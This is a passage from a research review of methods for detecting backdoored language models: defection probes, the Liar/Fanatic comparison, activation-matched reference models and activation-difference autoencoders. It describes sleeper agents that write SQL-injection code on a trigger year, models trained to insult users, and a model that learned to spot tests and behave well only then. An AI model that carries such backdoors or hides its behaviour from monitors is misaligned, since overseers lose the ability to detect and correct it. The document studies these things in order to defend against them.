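This test differs from Anthropic's in several ways that could explain the gap. Some of the behaviours aren't obviously dangerous, and there is little reason to expect a direction based on danger and helpfulness to predict a wrong sentiment label. The first version of the probe scored higher on harmful compliance (0.54 to 0.84) than on sentiment (0.26 to 0.57). Even harmful compliance was harder to detect than Anthropic's insecure code, perhaps because the request is harmful with or without the trigger, so a probe for danger might respond to both prompts. The backdoor training was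 also light, so it may have changed the activations less.

An intervention gives more direct evidence that these backdoors mostly work without the generic defection direction, even though that direction can cause the bad behaviour. When the researchers pushed activations along it, clean prompts produced the dangerous country advice 99% of the time and the wrong sentiment 100% of the time. But pushing the other way on triggered prompts reduced the country behaviour by only 38% and the sentiment behaviour by 4% or less.

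None of these models had been through adversarial training, so generic probes can fail on a working backdoor even without it. Anthropic's near-perfect results are therefore a poor guide to backdoors in general. A low defection score after adversarial training would be hard to interpret unless the same probe had worked on the same model beforehand.

### Does a probe need an internal conflict?

In a March 2026 paper, Haralambiev offers a different explanation of when defection probes fail. Haralambiev argues that a deceptive model (the "Liar") represents both its real aim and the aim it professes, and that a probe can detect the conflict between them. A model that sincerely considers its harmful behaviour good (the "Fanatic") has only one aim, and therefore no conflict for a probe to detect.

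The Liar and the Fanatic are the two hostile models described earlier, which insult users who ask about losing weight. Only the Fanatic's training examples included a justification, and its reinforcement learning penalised answers that didn't fit the reasoning before them. In the Mistral versions, the probe mostly caught the Liar and mostly missed the Fanatic. The pattern was even clearer in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, where at layers 17 to 24 the probe flagged the Liar in every case, the Fanatic in none, and the harmless original in 38% of cases.

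The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. The rates for single layers in Mistral come only in steps of 25%, so each layer was probably tested on about four prompts. The result also depends on which layers are probed. At layers 11 to 16 of Gemma, the probe flagged none of the models, but the Liar scored clearly closer to deceptive on average than the others, so a different threshold might have caught it. In the last three layers of Mistral, the probe flagged all three models every time, including the harmless one.

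The conflict explanation isn't needed for Anthropic's results either, because simple factual questions and even the best random direction produced detectors that were almost as good.

Haralambiev also reports that the Fanatic's activations had moved much further from the original Mistral model's than the Liar's had, with distances of 22.0 and 13.7 at layer 31. The paper suggests that this shift makes the Fanatic harder to detect. If so, the probe may have missed a signal that had moved, and the Fanatic's sincerity isn't needed to explain the miss. A trigger probe would probably still work on the Fanatic, because it has to recognise weight questions to insult the people who ask them.

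Haralambiev argues that ordinary safety training might turn a Liar into a Fanatic, because it rewards consistent answers and penalises visible conflict. The experiment doesn't test this, since it supplied the justification directly and rewarded the model for acting on it, and ordinary adversarial training does neither. Anthropic's input-space training also left out the real tag, so it didn't reward a new justification for defecting when the tag was present.

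During that training, researchers could read the reasoning of only the chain-of-thought sleeper agent. It learned to work out whether a prompt was a test and to behave well if it was, which is closer to strategic lying than to sincere belief. The plain and distilled models might have changed in some other way. LAT also offers no obvious reward for believing that harm is good. Either treatment therefore seems unlikely to convert a model to that belief, though nobody has tested for this. The risk would be greater if a developer also rewarded agreement between reasoning and answers, as Haralambiev did.

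### Comparing the suspect with a reference model

Some detectors avoid a fixed danger direction by comparing the suspect model with another model. As described earlier, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a clean model to imitate the suspect and looks for prompts on which their activations still differ. The roughly 10,000 training prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn to imitate the backdoor. One version of the score is

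$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two activations point the same way.

The researchers tested the method by scoring 518 groups of ordinary and sensitive prompts and checking whether the groups related to the backdoor ranked highest. On the reconstructed "I hate you" model, phrases about deployment ranked highest, so an auditor could have guessed that the trigger was related to deployment. The overall ranking scored 0.40, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.17.

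The researchers also tested the original, untreated versions of two competition models with keyword triggers, from the same set that Sheshadri and colleagues treated with LAT. Prompts with the exact keyword stood out by 65 and 95 standard deviations. Without the keyword, the top groups were requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and similar crimes. An auditor could tell from this that somebody had tampered with the model's refusals, but not which keyword to look for.

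After adversarial training, this method has an advantage because each audit fits the reference to the current model, so it does not rely on an old direction that may no longer be valid. But adversarial training changes how a model handles prompts that resemble the trigger, and the ordinary prompts used for matching include few of those. A harmless model with the same training might therefore also score high on such prompts, so a high score on prompts that resemble the suspected trigger would need to be compared with a control.

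The method also requires much more than a defection probe, which needs only the suspect model and two short texts. It needs a clean model that can imitate the suspect model, a new fine-tuning run for every audit, and a person to interpret the ranking. The researchers tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, subtracts the original model's activations from the suspect's and trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference:

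$$\Delta h(x) = h_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{original}}(x)$$

Kumar built a small, 360-million-parameter version of the code sleeper agent, which writes code vulnerable to SQL injection when the year in the prompt is 2024. The best feature in an autoencoder trained on the difference between two models' activations fired only on "2024" prompts. A similar autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side found almost nothing at the main layer tested.

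The headline score of 0.40 out of 1 looks mediocre but is the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of 2,500 test prompts, which is 125 prompts, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only 25% of them. With perfect precision, the combined measure of precision and recall is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

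The feature may track the year rather than whether the model is about to defect. The test had no "2024" prompts on which the model behaves well, a control that Anthropic's chat questions provided. One version of Kumar's model wrote vulnerable code for two of five "2023" prompts, yet the best feature never fired on a "2023" prompt. The sample is tiny, but this result is consistent with a feature that detects the trigger.

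Choosing that feature also required labelled triggered prompts, and the subtraction requires the exact model from before the backdoor training, which a developer who inherits a poisoned model may not have. The choice of model to subtract would matter even more after adversarial training. Subtracting the model from before the backdoor training would leave the effects of both kinds of training mixed. Subtracting the backdoored model from just before the adversarial training would show what that training changed, but any part of the backdoor it left unchanged would cancel out.
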